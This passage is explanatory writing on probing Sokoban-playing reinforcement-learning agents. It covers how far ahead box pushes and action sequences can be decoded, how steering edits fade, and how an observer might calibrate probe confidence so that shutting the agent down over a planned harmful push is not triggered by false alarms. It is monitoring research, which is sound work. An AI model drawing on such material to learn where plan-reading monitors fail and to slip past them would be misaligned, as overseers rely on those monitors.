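The agent often changes a plan read in the first few ticks. Once the plan has settled, a probe can predict box moves dozens of steps ahead. Trust in a reading should therefore depend on both how long the network has worked on the board and how far ahead the predicted move is.

### Box moves 50 steps ahead

Taufeeque and colleagues checked how early their box probe predicted the pushes that the DRC(3,3) agent made. Fifty steps in advance, it had predicted at least 90% of them. The abstract of their 2024 paper describes this as predicting the agent's future actions, but the result covers only box moves, not the walking between pushes.

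A prediction made far ahead of a push can still come late in the episode, which may explain how such accuracy fits with the poor plans at the start of hard levels, where F1 was only 51% when the agent began to pace. The team's probe data left out the first five steps, and episodes lasted at most 120 steps. A reading taken 50 steps before a push could therefore come from anywhere between about step 5 and step 70, and many plans have settled well before step 70. Episodes shorter than 50 steps provide no readings at this distance.

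The two figures also measure different things. Checking how many of the agent's actual pushes were in the plan measures recall, which ignores wrong arrows. Suppose 20 pushes remain, and the decoded plan has 18 of them right but also contains 18 arrows that the agent never follows. Recall is 90%, but precision is 50%, so F1 is only 0.64.

Even when 90% of individual pushes are predicted correctly, the share of plans predicted entirely correctly can be much lower. If errors were independent, a plan with 20 pushes would be entirely right only 12% of the time. The true share is probably higher, since errors on neighbouring squares of a route tend to occur together.

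The team also tested a ResNet with nine blocks and no memory. A probe on all its layers together predicted 80% of box moves 50 steps ahead. This network computes its plan from scratch at every step, and the plan doesn't improve as the episode goes on. A probe can therefore predict moves far ahead even when the agent carries no plan over from earlier steps.

### Predicting the next five actions

A map of arrows doesn't show which actions the agent will take next, or in what order. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tested how well those actions can be predicted in Sokoban, which is a harder task. They trained four types of agent and gave part of each agent's internal computation to a separate network, the predictor.

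| Agent | How it chooses moves | What the predictor received |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | hand-written search in a learned model of the game | the most visited sequence of simulated moves |
| Thinker | learned search in a learned model of the game | all simulated moves and a summary of the search |
| DRC(3,3) | recurrent network without an explicit model | the hidden states at every tick |
| IMPALA | convolutional network without memory or a model | the output of the last convolutional layer |

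The predictor also received the current board and the action the agent had just chosen. It was a convolutional network followed by a three-layer Transformer, so it could do much more computation than a linear probe. A prediction counted as correct only if it got all of the next five actions right.

With 50,000 training examples, access to MuZero's plan raised accuracy at predicting its sequence of actions from 40% to 87%. If errors were independent, accuracy per action would have risen from 83% to 97%. Thinker's plans brought a similar gain. MuZero may still depart from its plan, because it searches again before every move.

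The DRC's hidden states helped only moderately with prediction, as did the activations of IMPALA, which Chung and colleagues class as a non-planning agent. They note that the gain could come from stored plans or just from a more convenient description of the board. Classing IMPALA as non-planning is also doubtful, because probes can read long-term plans in other convolutional networks without memory.

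The DRC may still have a useful plan despite its modest gain. Chung and colleagues trained it for 25 million transitions, a tenth as many as Bush and colleagues used for their main agent. The predictor also had to work out the order of moves from activations that seem to store the plan square by square. It had far fewer labels to learn from, with one sequence of five actions per board, compared with 64 labels per board for a square-by-square probe.

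The predictor did about as well with the DRC's hidden state from the last tick alone as with the states from every tick. So the earlier states add little once the last one is available, at least in ordinary play. This comparison doesn't show how well the predictor would do with only an early tick's state.

The team also tried to predict whether the agent would stand on a randomly chosen blue square within five steps, where the colour had no effect on reward. Internal states did not improve this prediction for the DRC or IMPALA, probably because the agents had no reason to keep track of the colour. An agent's activations may therefore contain little information about things that matter to an observer but don't affect the agent's reward.

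### Simulating the agent instead

Chung and colleagues compared predictions based on the agent's internal state with predictions based on a simulation, in which the agent ran for five steps in a learned model of the game. With an accurate model, the simulation worked very well for the DRC and IMPALA, and even beat the predictions from the plans of MuZero and Thinker.

They then made the game harder to model by shrinking the model, cancelling a quarter of the agent's actions at random, or displaying the agent up to one step away from its true position. Simulated agents now faced boards unlike any in training. In one example, the smaller model let the agent push a box through a wall. Accuracy in predicting actions generally fell less when the predictor used the plans of MuZero and Thinker than when it used simulations of the other two agents. Results for the blue square were mixed.

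This comparison favours explicit plans over simulation when the model is poor. It does not show the same advantage for a DRC's hidden states, because the plans and the simulations came from different agents.

In ordinary Sokoban, simulation can predict the behaviour of an agent that always takes its highest-scoring action perfectly, because neither the game nor the agent involves chance. The observer must be able to copy both, including the network's memory. A probe is more useful where no good simulator exists, or where the observer wants to know about a plan that the agent may later drop.

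### Other agents since 2025

Later research has extended prediction to other tasks, with weaker results. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) examines recurrent agents that learned to forage in an open environment. A decoder could use the agents' internal state to predict their position relative to the starting point better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps ahead, and its accuracy improved over training. But a decoder could beat chance whether or not the agents had a plan, because an agent can't travel far in a few steps and may have habitual routes.

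When Arghal and colleagues decoded move sequences from the language model GPT-OSS-20B, the share they got entirely right kept falling with length, from 7.3% at five moves to 5.0% at six and 3.8% at seven. Later moves are evidently harder to read than the first, which they decoded correctly 66.5% of the time. If every move were that readable and errors were independent, about 13% of five-move sequences would be entirely right.

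### What happens when steering stops

An agent can easily change its plan again after researchers write one into its network. In a nearly empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues used their box probe to steer the agent for four steps, and it followed all four instructions. When they stopped steering at the fifth step, the agent found a shorter route from its current position and abandoned the written one. They report that this usually happens when the written plan is worse than one the agent can find itself.

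An edit to the plan can last when the alternatives are equally good. In the level where the agent normally walks right, turns back and goes left, editing the plan on the first step alone made the agent follow the chosen path, left or right, without turning back.

Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that some of the plans they wrote into the agent's state failed to last because each edit changed only the square where the agent, box or target was. Activity on the other squares still supported the original route. Their later test with two competing routes fits this explanation. They wrote most of each route into the starting state, and the longer one could win without further edits. How much of a route an edit covers may therefore matter as much as how often researchers repeat it.

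Bush and colleagues kept marking the short route as unused until the episode ended, so their high success rates don't show whether a worse plan would have lasted by itself. In the Cutoff levels they stopped early, but by then the agent had avoided the trap, and solving the level was also its best way to earn reward.

A single edit is worth trying first when the agent is choosing between equally good routes. Steering it onto a worse route will probably take repeated edits, at least until the agent has made a push it can't undo. It also helps to keep decoding the plan for several steps after the last edit, to see whether the agent returns to its own route. The two levels above support this advice, but a proper test would compare single and repeated edits of the same strength on the same boards.

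### Training and scoring probes for early ticks

A probe intended for early ticks should have early ticks in its training data. Otherwise it may miss plans that the agent encodes differently at those ticks, and its confidence reflects only how reliable settled plans are. Researchers can get enough early examples by adding episodes with thinking steps and recording every tick. This advice is an inference that neither Sokoban team tested. The extra work should be small, since Bush and colleagues refitted their probes for each training checkpoint with only 1,000 episodes. If the probe is meant to forecast what the agent does, the labels should be its eventual moves. If the probe is meant to read the agent's current plan, they should be branch labels.

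Scores should be reported by both tick and lead time, because a good average can hide a poor result at the first tick or for distant moves. Bush and colleagues reported F1 by tick, and Taufeeque and colleagues reported the AUC of their path channels by lead time. Combining the two breakdowns would show, for example, whether distant pushes become readable at later ticks than near ones.

An arrow has no lead time if the agent never makes the move it predicts. Researchers can therefore report recall by tick and lead time, but they have to report precision by tick alone, or group the arrows by something known when the probe reads them, such as their distance from the box. They should also give the number of moves behind each score, since only long episodes contribute to the longest lead times.

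During thinking steps, lead time is best counted from the first step on which the agent can move. Otherwise, a push on the agent's tenth free move would appear to get closer with every thinking step, even if neither the board nor the plan had changed.

### One confidence threshold at two ticks

A probe can attach a confidence to each arrow by converting its logits into probabilities:

confidence(k) = exp(logit(k)) / sum of exp(logit(j)) over all five classes j

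These confidences are calibrated if they match how often the arrows are right, so that arrows with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Confidences that are calibrated at the last tick of ordinary steps may not be calibrated at the first tick of an episode.

In the following invented example, an observer relies on every arrow with a confidence of at least 0.8. The agent takes five thinking steps before it moves.

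| | Tick 1 | Tick 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrows with confidence of at least 0.8 | 200 | 500 |
| Arrows among these that the agent later follows | 110 | 460 |
| Share followed | 55% | 92% |
| Arrows with confidence of at least 0.95 | 100 | 400 |
| Arrows among these that the agent later follows | 58 | 384 |
| Share followed | 58% | 96% |

The threshold of 0.8 works at tick 15 but is unreliable at tick 1, where the agent doesn't follow 45% of the arrows. Raising it to 0.95 hardly helps, because the network can store a greedy draft as strongly as a final plan. If the observer shut the agent down whenever the agent seemed to be planning a harmful push, many of the shutdowns at tick 1 would be unnecessary. Chung and colleagues warn about such false alarms.

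One remedy is to divide the logits by a number T, chosen separately for each tick on episodes not used to train the probe. Suppose only two classes are plausible and the leading one is ahead by 2.4. Its confidence is then 0.92, which suits tick 15 in the example. At tick 1, a T of 12 would reduce the lead to 0.2 and the confidence to 0.55. The predicted class stays the same, so the correction keeps the observer from trusting the early plan too much but doesn't make the plan any better.

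Calibrating by tick number alone is not enough, because an early draft, such as the greedy path in the corridor levels, may be right only if the agent has to move at once. The confidence should therefore come from episodes with the same amount of waiting left, on levels of similar difficulty. This advice is also an inference, because the Sokoban studies score their probes by F1 and AUC, neither of which shows whether confidences are calibrated.

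### Waiting for the plan to stop changing

Another safeguard is to rely on a route only after it has stayed the same for several ticks, which would filter out drafts that the network soon drops. In Bush and colleagues' hand-built levels, requiring three matching ticks would exclude the impossible route that disappeared after the second tick, but not the plan that sent two boxes to one target for three ticks, while requiring five would exclude both.

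The stricter rule would also fail with longer corridors. With corridors of length 14, the agent still failed more than half of the levels when it moved after tick 9. On those levels, the greedy first push had probably been in the plan for most of that time. In the drawings, another piece of path was still growing from the far end of the corridor, which may be a better warning sign. An observer should therefore wait until the whole plan has stopped growing, not just the arrow of interest, and check that each route connects a box to a target.

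Nobody has measured how many ticks such a rule needs or how many errors it would prevent. Comparing only the last tick of each step would avoid false changes caused by channels that do different jobs at different ticks. But in ordinary play the agent moves every three ticks, so it could make the push before the observer has finished waiting. Forcing the agent to stand still would prevent this but might change what it does.

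A stable reading also doesn't guarantee that the agent will succeed. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a level in which their agent keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target. A stable reading could correctly show that plan, but the two boxes would never both end up on the target.
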